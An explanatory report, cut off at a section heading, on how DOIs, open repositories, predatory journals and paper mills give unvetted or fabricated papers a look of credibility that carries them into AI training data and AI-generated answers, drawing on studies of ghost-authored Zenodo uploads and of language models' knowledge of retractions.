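# How unvetted papers gain scholarly credibility and reach AI training data and AI answers

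## What a DOI, a repository page and a citation vouch for

Credibility laundering is the practice of giving an unchecked claim the outward marks of checked scholarship, so that later readers or machines treat it as vetted. These marks include a digital object identifier (DOI, a permanent registered name for a document or dataset), a page in a research repository, a journal title, a list of references and an entry in a catalogue of academic works. Each has a proper use, but most show only that a document exists or that somebody mentioned it. A reader in a hurry can easily mistake them for evidence that the claim was checked. Software can make the same mistake, and language models now learn from scholarly documents in bulk and look them up when answering questions.

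In a hypothetical case, the owner of a supplement company writes a twelve-page paper reporting that a mineral powder halves the length of migraines, based on a trial that never took place. The owner uploads the paper to an open repository (a site where researchers store papers, data or code for public use), lists two authors and an institute that exists only on the title page, and gets a DOI the same afternoon. A scholarly search engine lists the paper. Two more uploads cite it, and then the author of a review article cites all three after reading only the abstracts. A year later, somebody asks a chatbot what helps with migraines, and it answers that research supports the powder and links to the paper. Nobody has checked whether the trial took place, and only the company's owner has broken the rules of a service they ran or used.

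### How a DOI is made

The DOI Foundation maintains the DOI standard but leaves registration to agencies it accredits, each with its own field. The metadata organisation Dublin Core lists Crossref for journal articles, books and conference proceedings, DataCite for datasets, software and preprints, and others for film and television or for Chinese academic literature. According to the DOI Foundation's *The Community*, any individual or organisation can register a DOI through an agency. In practice, Crossref and DataCite take organisations as members, so a lone author usually gets a DOI by uploading to a repository that registers through one of them.

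A DOI starts with 10, followed by a number for the registrant, a slash and a suffix that the registrant chooses (Horton, 2015). The link leads to a central directory, which forwards the reader to a landing page describing the item. If the item moves, the registrant has to update the address, but the DOI stays the same. Horton, a data librarian at the London School of Economics, pointed out that Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA has a DOI, and so does *Holiday on the Buses*, a film that the *Radio Times* thought abysmal. Horton also found that the DOI Foundation's handbook covers identification, resolution and management but doesn't mention quality.

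A DOI comes with metadata, the descriptive fields that search engines and citation tools read. DataCite's *Towards richer metadata* (2022) lists six required fields: the DOI, creator, title, publication year, publisher and type of item. The depositor or the repository fills these in, and none of them records whether anyone reviewed the work. The schema also allows placeholders in place of real information. Its documentation gives standard codes for unknown values and includes a demonstration citation in which the creator, year, title and publisher are all placeholders, leaving only the word "Dataset" and the DOI, though it recommends thinking about how such a citation will look.

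Under DataCite's *DOI Registration Policy*, members may assign DOIs only to content for which they have responsibility. The policy explains this as stewardship, meaning that the member must be able to update the item and its metadata. A repository can meet that condition without anyone there having read the paper. Members may not resell DOIs or pass them on to third parties, and they should not give a new DOI to an identical version of something that already has one. The item must be of a kind that the metadata schema can describe, and the DOI must lead to a public landing page, although the content itself may stay closed.

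Crossref's *ISR part two* (2022) describes "a few very basic checks" on organisations that apply for membership. Crossref checks whether the applicant fits the membership criteria, seems able to meet the obligations, is barred by sanctions, has been expelled before, has misrepresented itself, or is already a member. In the preceding year it had admitted 2,322 new members and declined 39 applications, 34 of which came in effect from a single organisation that it had expelled in 2019. It does not examine members' editorial processes, including peer review. Crossref rarely expels members for misconduct, but in September 2022 it removed one that was registering DOIs for journals under the serial numbers of similarly named publications.

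This openness is deliberate. Crossref argues that new publishers need to join in order to show that they follow good practice, so requiring proof beforehand would shut them out, and that the community can judge them by their metadata once it is public. That is a reasonable case for a registry that had some 25,000 members in 167 countries by July 2026, according to Crossref's *PIDs in research infrastructure policy*. But it depends on somebody using the metadata to judge publishers. A person or program that checks only whether a paper has a DOI gains nothing from the metadata being public, and Crossref's *Integrity of the scholarly record (ISR)* states that a DOI record "is not a signal of quality".

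Crossref does some work on the record after deposit. It uses automatic rules to block metadata with obvious faults, but acknowledges in its *Schematron report* that they cannot catch everything. It also matches references and funders to known records. Since January 2025 it has added retractions from Retraction Watch, a database of withdrawn papers whose staff check each entry by hand, and it labels every retraction with its source. Retractions are the only outside judgement of a paper that enters the record, and they appear only after somebody has found a problem and a journal has acted. A paper with no retraction on its record may therefore be sound, or it may never have been examined.

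Ondis (2016) writes in *Beyond the DOI to richer metadata*, a piece for Crossref, that "a DOI is a tool, not a badge of honor." According to Ondis, a Crossref DOI signals that the content's owner would like it to be formally cited and thinks it is worth keeping.

Yarkoni's 2015 blog post *Now I am become DOI, destroyer of gatekeeping worlds* traces the habit of treating a DOI as a mark of quality to the history of who issued them. For years, established publishers were almost the only bodies issuing DOIs, so having one usually meant that a work had gone through a journal with at least nominal peer review. Some journals strengthened the habit by keeping material outside the formal literature off their reference lists. DOIs later became easier to get, and Yarkoni got one for the post for free by installing a plugin and pressing a few buttons. Yarkoni had no data but suspected that readers who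 treat a DOI as a mark of quality examine the evidence less carefully.

Some publishers do not register DOIs at all. Crossref's *Membership operations* warns of websites that display DOI-like strings nobody has registered. Pasting such a string into a browser as a link shows only whether it is registered; an unregistered one leads to an error page.

### Archiving, indexing, citation, moderation and review

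DOI registration is one of several steps that can add a detail to a paper's page. A page showing three or four of these details makes the paper look well checked, even when none of the steps involved checking it. The table shows what a reader can rely on in each case.

| Step | What takes place | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An organisation enters a name, link and description with a DOI agency | The name is unique and should lead to a page about the item |
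| Archiving | A preservation service stores a copy | The text should outlive its publisher's website |
| Indexing | A searchable catalogue of academic works, such as Google Scholar or PubMed, lists the item | People can find it; anything more depends on that catalogue's entry rules |
| Citation | Another document names the item as a source | Somebody mentioned it, perhaps to disagree |
| Moderation | Staff or volunteers screen a submission | It looks like scholarship and sits in the right category |
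| Peer review | Specialists read a manuscript and advise the editor | Competent people looked for faults, though they may have missed some |

People most often assume that archiving comes with a DOI. A DOI is meant to provide permanence, but that depends on somebody else keeping a copy. Under the terms on Crossref's *Become a member* page, members need only make "best efforts" to arrange archiving. Martin Eve, a developer at Crossref, looked up the preservation status of 7,438,037 randomly sampled DOIs for *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* (2024). In a later article, *A quarter of online journal articles are not digitally archived*, Eve reported that 58 per cent were in at least one of eight archives and that almost 28 per cent appeared to have no preservation.

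Citation counts also depend on which references Crossref members choose to list. Crossref's *Add references* encourages members to deposit the reference lists of their own publications, which feed its Cited-by service. The resulting count doesn't show whether the citing author read the work, and citations in two further uploads helped the migraine paper seem credible in this way.

Moderation and peer review are easier to confuse, since in both a person looks at the paper before it appears. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, the moderators are subject specialists and do turn papers away, but the page *Volunteer Moderators* describes their work as "quick checks". If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, expects to post papers within three days, and its *Moderation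 Policy* says that it does not peer-review papers or evaluate them thoroughly. A peer reviewer is supposed to check whether the methods can support the conclusion. Reviewers often disagree and sometimes miss gross errors, and Yarkoni argued that a persistent author can eventually get almost anything into some reviewed journal. Even so, peer review is the only step in the table meant to test the paper's claim.

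### Why researchers deposit unreviewed work

Self-deposit, which means placing one's own unreviewed document in a repository or on a preprint server, is not in itself suspect. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review, and in several sciences preprints are the normal way to read new work. CERN Courier (2026) describes arXiv as the long-standing main channel for circulating papers in physics, mathematics and computer science ahead of review. Review can take many months, and a preprint lets other researchers use or criticise a result in the meantime.

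Repositories also hold a great deal that no journal would print, such as datasets, code, technical manuals and conference posters. This material was awkward to cite before it had DOIs, so the people who produced it got little credit. Horton described the DOI as an investment in making data citable, and others can check a dataset that they can find and cite. Repositories let researchers with no university post upload papers for free and let readers with no library subscription open them. Crossref similarly makes it easier for small publishers to join. It waives fees in the poorest countries, and more than half of its members have joined through sponsors, according to its membership page.

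Someone who posts an honest preprint does not claim that it has passed peer review. Problems arise when an author invents data or co-authors, or when someone later refers to the paper by its DOI but leaves out the word "preprint".

### Two ways into an AI system, and what they mean for correction

A document can reach an AI system through training or through search. In pretraining, a developer gathers a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and filters it, often with small models that score each document for quality. The language model then repeatedly predicts the next fragment of the text, and each error leads to a slight adjustment of its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A paper leaves a diffuse influence on these parameters rather than a stored file with a source attached, so a claim from an unreviewed upload may be hard to tell apart from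 one from a careful trial.

Retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question. The system turns the question into a search, ranks the results and places the text of some pages in the model's input. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so if a page disappears, later answers have to draw on something else.

OpenAI and Anthropic each use separate crawlers to collect material for training and for search. Site owners can block either of OpenAI's crawlers, and a change to the search setting takes about 24 hours to take effect. Anthropic says on its help page that blocking its training crawler signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of training datasets. Both companies are describing site owners' choices, not the correction of errors, but the same difference in timing applies to corrections, which reach search sooner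 than training data.

If the repository withdraws the migraine paper, DataCite's *Best Practices for DOI Registration* recommends that it put up a "tombstone page" explaining why the item is gone, and remove the DOI from the public index while keeping the link working. A system that runs a new search will then find the notice or nothing, provided no copies survive elsewhere, but a model that had already learned the claim in training will be unaffected.

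A later model might learn of the withdrawal if its training data includes the notice, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The test was meant to be easy, because the articles had drawn heavy attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 identified 19. Their explanations, where detailed, were usually wrong. The models often replied that the abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had scanned the text without using what they had learned in training, so a different prompt might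 do somewhat better. Thelwall notes that chat services with web search can check for retractions directly.

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether a developer could remove a claim from a trained model. They used claims from papers in Dolma, a public training corpus, including papers that journals later retracted. They wrote two sets of differently phrased questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and then tested it on the other. If the claim were gone, both scores should have dropped. For the retracted papers, one method cut the exact-answer score of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 88 to 45 per cent on the questions used for forgetting, but only from 85 to 78 per cent on the rest, so the model had mostly lost the answers to particular wordings. A second method, applied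 to Llama 3 8B, cut the score on the other set from 76 to 13 per cent, but it also lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 65 to 51.

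## Self-deposited papers in open repositories

The migraine paper got its DOI in an afternoon because its author needed nobody's approval to post it on Zenodo, a general-purpose repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can publish a paper there immediately, and the DOI follows within seconds. CERN built Zenodo for research that had no other repository, such as data from small fields or papers by people whose institutions don't have one. People have also used it to post fabricated papers in bulk. In the best-documented case, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found 1,655 such papers under the names of two journals that do not exist.

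### From upload to DOI

A depositor on Zenodo uploads the files, chooses a type such as dataset, poster or journal article, and fills in a form with the title, authors, description, date, publisher and related works. If a publisher has already given the paper a DOI, the depositor enters it. Otherwise Zenodo assigns one. Depositors can also reserve a DOI, which lets an author cite an unreleased dataset in an article, according to the library guide of the Graduate Institute in Geneva.

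Zenodo asks people who deposit previously published work to name the original publisher. *Uploading and tagging publication on Zenodo*, a guide from the European research project RI-VIS, tells them to enter the original publication date. A record created in 2026 for a 2021 journal article therefore shows the journal's name and the 2021 date, and someone who invented both the article and the journal can create a record that looks the same.

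Zenodo does screen uploads, but for spam. On its help page *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*, it describes an automatic classifier that approves, blocks or holds back users, sometimes after their papers have gone online. The classifier combines fixed rules, open data and machine-learning models trained on human moderators' earlier decisions. In *What can I do to avoid spam detection?*, Zenodo advises depositors to register with an institutional email address, because very little spam comes from such accounts. It also recommends specific titles, full author names with affiliations, and links to related research, all of which a language model can write, although it can't supply the email address.

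Zenodo explains in *What are the criteria for a user to be safelisted?* that it safelists users when neither software nor staff take their uploads for spam, without reviewing the uploads' quality. New users cannot be on the safelist, since they join it by uploading something.

### The web page and the metadata

Once a paper is public, search engines may crawl its web page, and other services can collect its metadata without visiting the page. If Zenodo has not safelisted a user, it may keep the web pages of that user's uploads out of search engines or lower them in search results.

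Two open Zenodo records from 2026 have such a restriction: *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a position paper by Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and colleagues, and a statement on research integrity by the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin (AIAL, 2026). Both have DOIs, and the code of both pages includes the tag "noindex, nofollow", a request that search engines not list the page or follow its links. Zenodo gives no reason for the tag on either page. Both records come from identifiable academics, so the tag is not a judgment of a paper's honesty.

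The metadata spreads separately, partly through DataCite, where Zenodo registers its DOIs. DataCite's help page *DOI States* distinguishes "Findable" DOIs, which appear in DataCite's public search and programming interface, from "Registered" ones, which still work as links but appear in neither. Anyone can collect the metadata of Findable DOIs through live queries, OAI-PMH (a standard protocol for bulk collection), or an annual file of everything public. In January 2026 DataCite released a file covering 108 million DOIs and announced a monthly version. Zenodo also provides metadata directly, and OpenAIRE's *Zenodo guide* says all of Zenodo's open content is available to third parties through OAI-PMH.

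The metadata of a restricted upload probably still circulates. Zenodo's examples of restrictions concern search engines and search rankings, not DOI records, and Brzozowski and Chung found all 1,655 of their suspect DOIs active at DataCite and open to collection. They did not report whether Zenodo had safelisted the uploaders or tagged the pages, so their finding doesn't confirm this. Zenodo also offers metadata in bulk. In *Zenodo performance*, Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge (2026) blamed slow service partly on crawlers, harvesters and AI systems, and asked operators who want metadata at scale to use OAI-PMH and bulk files instead of the live search.

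### Names that language models produce by default

Brzozowski, of the Samsung AI Center in Warsaw, and Chung, who also works at the University of Warsaw, came to study repositories by accident. In earlier work, Brzozowski and colleagues were recovering traces of training material from language models and kept finding a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in models trained on unrelated subjects. Anthropic's Claude had written the training texts and used the same invented expert in all of them. A web search for Dr. Rodriguez then turned up more invented experts.

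To find out which names models favour, the two researchers wrote 30 requests for a single fictional expert, such as a short biography of a marine biologist, 30 for pairs of experts and 30 for trios. They ran the single-expert requests on nine versions of Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about ten of OpenAI's GPT models, and ran the pair and trio requests on some of these models. They then counted the names in the replies.

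When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66 per cent of replies. When asked for two people, it used both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in seven of 30 replies (23 per cent). Gemini used Aris Thorne in 93 per cent of replies about one expert and paired that name with Lena Petrova in 37 per cent of replies about two people. The GPT models used Elara Voss most often, in at most 23 per cent of replies, and didn't regularly pair it with another name.

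The pairs are stronger evidence than the single names, because two unrelated documents are unlikely to both put an Elena Vasquez beside a Marcus Chen by chance. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that real people have these names, but say that in the cases they document, they found nobody of that name in the stated field at the stated institution.

Newer models do this less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the name Elena Vasquez in 6 per cent of single replies and never produced the pair. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, but other changes in training could also explain it. Each test used 30 requests, so a single reply shifts a result by more than three percentage points.

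Searches for Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, a pair of names Claude often uses, returned 515 web pages, 460 of which had both names in the title or the search engine's description. Some were novels whose writers may not have noticed that their heroes had a model's default names. Others presented the pair as faculty, volcano experts or satisfied customers. A therapy practice in Toronto listed Elena Vasquez without Marcus Chen, alongside other names Claude often uses, and took its staff portraits from a stock-photo site.

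### The 1,655 papers on Zenodo

In this report, a ghost author is an invented person listed as an author, although in publishing the phrase more often means an uncredited writer. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles instead of ghost authors. The titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, had appeared alongside the default names in their earlier searches, and neither had an exact match in Crossref. Of the 1,661 records found, 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs. The other six were genuine articles from a real journal with a similar name, deposited by their authors under the publisher's DOIs.

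Through 2025, one or two of these papers appeared each month. The published counts then rose to 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April, an average of more than 25 a day. These counts are best treated as approximate, because they add up to slightly more than the total of 1,655. The papers were dated from 2020 to 2023. The steady pace suggests a script, and Brzozowski and Chung conclude that somebody automated the uploads.

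Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not used her name. Liam Chen had 74 and Sofia Jensen 48, while eight Italian-sounding names had exactly 17 each. Of the most frequent authors, only Vasquez had appeared as a default name in the model tests. She is listed on fewer than one paper in twenty, so a filter for her name would have missed nearly all of the batch. The case against most of the listed authors therefore rests on the pattern of the batch, not on a search for each person.

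The two journals have working websites, which publish PDFs under the same titles and display DOIs that, according to Brzozowski and Chung, nobody has registered. The websites also claim real ISSNs, the serial numbers that identify periodicals. One of these belongs to a Chinese materials journal that the commercial index Scopus has covered since 1993. Brzozowski and Chung see the Zenodo uploads as an upgrade to this older scheme, with working DOIs replacing the unregistered ones. The shared titles and authors are consistent with this view, but Brzozowski and Chung did not identify who runs the websites or who made the uploads.

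As of May 2026, none of the 1,655 papers was in Semantic Scholar, a large free index of academic work, and real papers had not begun to cite them. Brzozowski and Chung write that the infrastructure for contaminating the scholarly record is in place but that the contamination "has not yet propagated". This is easy to miss because they also write in their introduction that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index ghost names without verification. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, quotes the remark about indexing but omits the finding about the 1,655 papers. Brzozowski and Chung did find two other ghost papers in Semantic Scholar, both by Elara Voss. One was from a conference in North Macedonia and had a valid DOI. The other was from a journal on a well-known list of predatory publishers and gave a false Max Planck affiliation.

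### Testing a record for backdating

Brzozowski and Chung call the gap between the dates on these papers and the dates of their DOIs proof of deliberate backdating. DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* explains that the "registered" date is when the DOI became public in the global directory, while the "published" date comes from the item's metadata, which on Zenodo the depositor writes. Comparing the two is sound because the depositor can choose only the "published" date. The "created" date also matters when a DOI has spent a long time as a draft, since a DOI drafted in 2022 and made public in 2026 would have a late registration date for an innocent reason.

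But an honest deposit of an old article also produces a gap, since the guides tell authors to enter the original date. Other repositories also let depositors set dates. Figshare's *How to edit the publication dates on your item* shows holders of free accounts how to set the date on which their work first appeared online. An early date alone therefore proves very little, and the other two signs that Brzozowski and Chung used also have innocent explanations.

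| Sign | How to check it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of the journal | Look for the exact title in Crossref and check who owns the ISSN | The journal was small, or closed before it ever registered a DOI |
| A publication date years before registration | Compare the "published", "created" and "registered" dates at DataCite | The author has deposited an old article |
| No link to a publisher's DOI | Look at the related works on the record | The article never had one, or the author left the field blank |

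The signs are stronger evidence together because an honest deposit usually lacks at least one of them. If an article is old, its publisher has normally left a record that the author can link to. The six genuine articles in the search had such links. Authors sometimes skip optional fields, though, so Brzozowski and Chung overstate the pattern when they write that legitimate deposits "invariably" include a link.

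The signs also overlap, since a defunct journal that never used DOIs would explain both the missing title and the missing link. A retired professor could innocently upload articles from such a journal that show all three signs. For a single paper, these signs are therefore only a reason to ask the author for a scan of the printed issue. The case against the 1,655 papers is much stronger. All of them are attributed to the same two untraceable journals, almost all were registered within two months, and one of the websites uses another journal's ISSN, a combination that honest authors would not plausibly produce.

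Brzozowski and Chung also found that the DOI prefix perfectly separated the fabricated papers from the genuine ones in their search. This works only within that search, because honest preprints and datasets on Zenodo have the same prefix, and a filter that rejected it would exclude a great deal of sound research.

The test would miss a more careful forger, who could leave the date unchanged, name no journal, or link to someone else's real article. The migraine paper would also pass, since its author never claimed a journal had published it. Default names may also become less useful as clues. Brzozowski told Maiberg that as text containing these names spreads across the web and into new training data, it will become harder to tell which model wrote a given text.

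### ResearchGate

Brzozowski and Chung used Google to search ResearchGate, a social network where researchers post papers, for each of the default names. After they removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand, 436 publication records remained. One profile, which ResearchGate had verified through an email address at a Nigerian university, listed 35 papers by May 2026. They covered server security, oil refining, farming advice and medical imaging, and nobody had cited any of them. The profile's owner was the last author on all 35, a position that in many fields goes to the head of the research group. A paper on linking farmers to markets listed both Elena Vasquez, a default name from Claude, and Aris Thorne, a default name from Gemini, as authors.

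To see whether such papers were becoming more common, the researchers counted the pages on which two of the default surnames appeared together. For comparison, they also counted pairs of similar surnames that models do not favour (such as Ramirez instead of Vasquez, and Weber instead of Voss). The comparison pairs stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026, while the count for the default surnames began to rise in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. All six default surnames rose together, although the models behind them came out at different times, so Brzozowski and Chung suspect that a wave of paper-writing tools drove the increase rather than the release of any single model.

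They had dates for 239 of the 436 records. They believe ResearchGate set these dates at upload, so they propose using them to estimate when a given model was in use. The farming paper casts doubt on this because it is dated October 2024, seven months before the release of the oldest Claude models they tested. Either earlier models already favoured these names, or uploaders can influence the date. The rise over time is still hard to dismiss, because it appears only in the surnames that models favour.

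ResearchGate seems to have done very little screening, judging by what stayed online. The Nigerian profile gained papers from August 2023 to April 2026, and the email address check did not cover the co-authors. Brzozowski and Chung did not test the site's moderation directly.

### Zenodo's rules on AI text, marketing and fake journals

The people who run Zenodo knew about the problem before the burst of uploads. In *The dark corners of open science*, a September 2025 talk at CERN about managing Zenodo, Ioannidis and Gruenpeter (2025) warned that AI-generated papers, plagiarism and predatory journals "pollute the scholarly graph", the web of links between papers, authors and citations.

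Zenodo has since tightened its rules on machine-written text. An earlier version of *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* mentioned such text only as one example of material unrelated to research. The current version gives it a separate category and excludes work produced largely by AI unless it has a verifiable connection to research done by people. That rules out raw chatbot output submitted as a paper, AI-written surveys with no substantial analysis of their own, and invented findings presented as data.

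A companion page, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, allows authors to use AI to edit, translate, write code or search the literature if they check the results and take responsibility for them. They cannot list an AI tool as an author. Zenodo expects them to disclose substantial use of AI but will not remove a paper just because they didn't. Zenodo lists invented references and internal contradictions as warning signs, and says it would reject, for example, bulk uploads of AI-generated material.

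Zenodo also prohibits fake and predatory journals, and it doesn't let publishers save on DOI fees by depositing whole journals without permission. Both rules were already in the earlier version, so the 1,655 papers would have been unwelcome even before Zenodo expanded its rules on AI.

Zenodo treats misinformation less strictly than AI-generated content, arguing that research can include speculative or disputed ideas and that removing them too readily would limit academic freedom. Under a separate procedure, it may take down a disputed paper that has some basis in research, or attach links to any existing peer reviews. If AI generated the unsupported claims, the stricter AI rules apply, however the author describes the work.

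Moderators have limited means of applying these rules. Zenodo states that its moderators are not experts in the fields they cover and "cannot evaluate the scientific quality" of uploads. It leaves that to peer reviewers and to communities, which are collections on the site that specialists can curate. A moderator can notice 25 papers a day from one nonexistent journal, or a reference list full of titles that can't be found. But the migraine paper would appear as a single, tidy upload reporting a trial, and a moderator would have to contact the institute or the patients to learn that the trial never happened.

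Marketing is another grey area. Zenodo excludes anything whose main purpose is to promote a product or send readers to a paid service. Yet it hosts *The Zero-Click Paradigm Whitepaper* (2025), which a consulting business produced. It advises companies to aim for citation by AI systems and to become their "Default Recommendation", on the grounds that most searches now end without a click. The paper's Zenodo page links to the company's website and to a book on Amazon, and a note on the page describes the upload as a "citable release". A working paper about marketing is not necessarily an advertisement, so a moderator would have to decide whether this one is. Either way, the company gets a DOI and a page with the same layout as a clinical dataset's.

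Traces of a record remain after Zenodo removes it. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* states that nobody can delete a DataCite DOI, and that hiding its metadata does not affect copies other services have already collected. In December 2025, Zenodo made it easier for depositors to change or delete their own records during the first 30 days, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025). This helps an author who has uploaded the wrong file, but an aggregator may collect the metadata before the author corrects or deletes the record.

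### Bans at arXiv and human judgement at SocArXiv

Preprint servers have moderators look at papers before they go online, so a surge in submissions burdens them more. Engineering Archive's *AI slop* (2025) reported a rise from about 60 submissions a month to nearly 200, many from "independent researchers" who may or may not be real people. Spammers had already used the server to get papers into Google Scholar and make their citation records look better, but now the work of real authors became much harder to pick out.

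arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Two months later Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. arXiv needs "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, or a chatbot's leftover reminder to replace sample numbers with real ones. Dietterich's reasoning was that if authors did not check this much, nothing else in the paper can be trusted.

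Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing milder requirements. He told CERN Courier that authors could ask for reinstatement, that only some would need to submit peer-reviewed work first, and that the restriction would typically end after three such papers. arXiv finds offenders through a detection program and reader complaints.

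Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because research has many rules and few ways to enforce them. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that the ban could be enforced, pointing to an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and then hear the appeals. Richardson argued that if they punish only a few offenders to save time, the rest have little reason to stop.

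I find no easy answer to that objection in arXiv's own account of its workload.

Sigurðsson acknowledges that held-back submissions already put a major strain on staff and volunteers, and says that detection tools quickly go out of date as AI improves and users adapt. Reading each paper more closely would take still more time. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, has warned that moderators often cannot recognise AI slop from the abstract or even by skimming the full text (quoted on DSHR's Blog, 2026). Moderators used to judge a submission partly by how well it engaged with earlier research, but language models now imitate that well.

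The ban is also aimed more at carelessness than at fraud. Brzozowski and Chung found that the ghost-authored papers they studied cite real literature, so a search for invented references would not catch them. A year's suspension matters much less to somebody who makes up new authors for every paper than to a physicist with a career to protect. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed, which invented authors cannot do.

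In November 2025, SocArXiv stopped accepting most papers about AI to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy. It still took some empirical studies of AI in society, but for about three months it turned away new models, tests of models and theories about AI's future. The policy, later announced by its director, Philip Cohen, aims to keep out fraud, reduce the amount of AI-generated text and encourage authors to be open about their tools, without moderators spending too long on any one paper. SocArXiv is happy for authors to go elsewhere, for instance to aiXiv, which accepts papers written by language models.

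Cohen also rejected an arms race between detectors and generators. SocArXiv's moderators will rely on their own judgement rather than defer to automated systems, even if that makes decisions less uniform. This spares honest authors from being rejected by software without explanation, and it may suit a server whose moderators know the social sciences. This approach would be hard to copy at Zenodo, which accepts work from every field and whose moderators cannot judge the science.

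## Predatory journals, paper mills and the indexes that list them

Unlike Zenodo, journals usually claim that the papers they publish have been reviewed. Predatory journals charge fees and claim editorial standards, above all peer review, that they do not apply. If the owner of the supplement company paid one to publish the migraine paper, it would appear to be peer reviewed and would have a volume number, an acceptance date and perhaps an entry in an index that doctors trust.

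Such papers reach patients. Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019), in *Predatory journals*, describe a woman they call Jane, who had exhausted the standard treatments for breast cancer. Her alternative-medicine practitioner showed her an article about vitamin infusions, which gave them both hope. Jane's son-in-law, who was working on the definition of predatory publishing, recognized that the article came from a predatory journal.

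### What makes a journal predatory

In April 2019, 43 people from ten countries, including researchers, funders, librarians, patients and representatives of publishers, met in Ottawa to agree on a definition of predatory journals. They answered a survey in three rounds, with feedback between rounds, and debated for 12 hours. They defined predatory journals and publishers as those that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" and that give false or misleading information, depart from good editorial practice, hide how they work, or solicit papers aggressively and indiscriminately. A journal can qualify without doing all of these. It might advertise a fake impact factor, conceal its fees, or send flattering invitations to researchers in the wrong field.

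Grudniewicz and colleagues left peer review out of their definition of predatory journals because they considered it impossible to assess, though they acknowledge that negligent review is often a prominent feature of these journals. Many legitimate journals keep their reviewers' reports private, so an outsider cannot tell a confidential review from one that never took place. The group also left out low quality and intent to deceive, because an honest journal with little money can look much like a dishonest one. These omissions make the definition easier to apply, but a journal with a tidy website and sham reviews may not meet it, because outsiders cannot show that its claims about review are false.

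Honest journals can also be classed as predatory. A new journal must operate for a year before it can join the Directory of Open Access Journals, and its website may look amateurish. Dozens of journals appear both on published lists of good journals and on lists of bad ones. Some of the Ottawa group objected to the word "predatory" because it implies that every author is a victim, when some knowingly pay for a publication to list on their CV.

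Predatory journals have also become harder to recognize by appearance. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, an article for family doctors in Malaysia, warns that generative AI can now produce polished websites and convincing editorial policies, whereas crude sites and bad English used to give these journals away.

Predatory publishing is difficult to measure because the result depends on which journals are counted as predatory. Grudniewicz and colleagues compare the problem to aortic aneurysms, whose measured prevalence once varied fourfold with the definition doctors used. They cite a study of 46,000 researchers in Italy that found about 5 per cent had published in predatory journals, but a different list of journals could have given a different figure.

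### Paper mills, brokers and hijacked journals

A paper mill produces fabricated or low-value papers for sale and doesn't need a journal of its own. Its customers often work for institutions that only give credit for articles in indexed journals, so the mill tries to get its papers into ordinary journals. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) distinguishes mills from brokers, which sell authorship, and from predatory publishers. One business may fill several of these roles.

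The most detailed account of how they work together is *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, PNAS, 2025). Its lead author, Reese Richardson, is the researcher who doubted that arXiv could enforce its ban. One of its cases is the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian business that guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. The researchers reconstructed that list from Internet Archive copies of the site. It grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and included 188 titles in all. When an index dropped some of the journals, ARDA replaced them. A journal about HIV care had published a paper on roasting hazelnuts, and in five journals that the researchers examined closely, between 34 and 98.7 per cent of the articles fell outside the journal's stated subject.

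Some editors at respectable journals seem to help problematic papers through peer review. PLOS ONE, a large general-science journal, names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could test which editors had accepted problematic papers more often than chance would explain. They flagged 45 people, who made up 0.25 per cent of the journal's editors but had handled 1.3 per cent of its articles and 30.2 per cent of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. The test doesn't prove that any particular editor was dishonest, and the researchers could not tell commercial mills from informal circles of colleagues doing each other favours.

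The term "hijacked journal" has two meanings. It usually refers to a fake journal that copies the title and ISSN of a real one. The websites behind the Zenodo batch similarly claimed another journal's ISSN. Richardson and colleagues use the term for a once-legitimate journal whose editorial process a paper mill has taken over, and they suspect that this has happened to 17 of ARDA's 188 journals. Readers can identify a fake journal by comparing its web address with the real publisher's, but this doesn't work for a journal taken over by a paper mill, because its title, ISSN and index listings are genuine.

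### How the papers enter indexes

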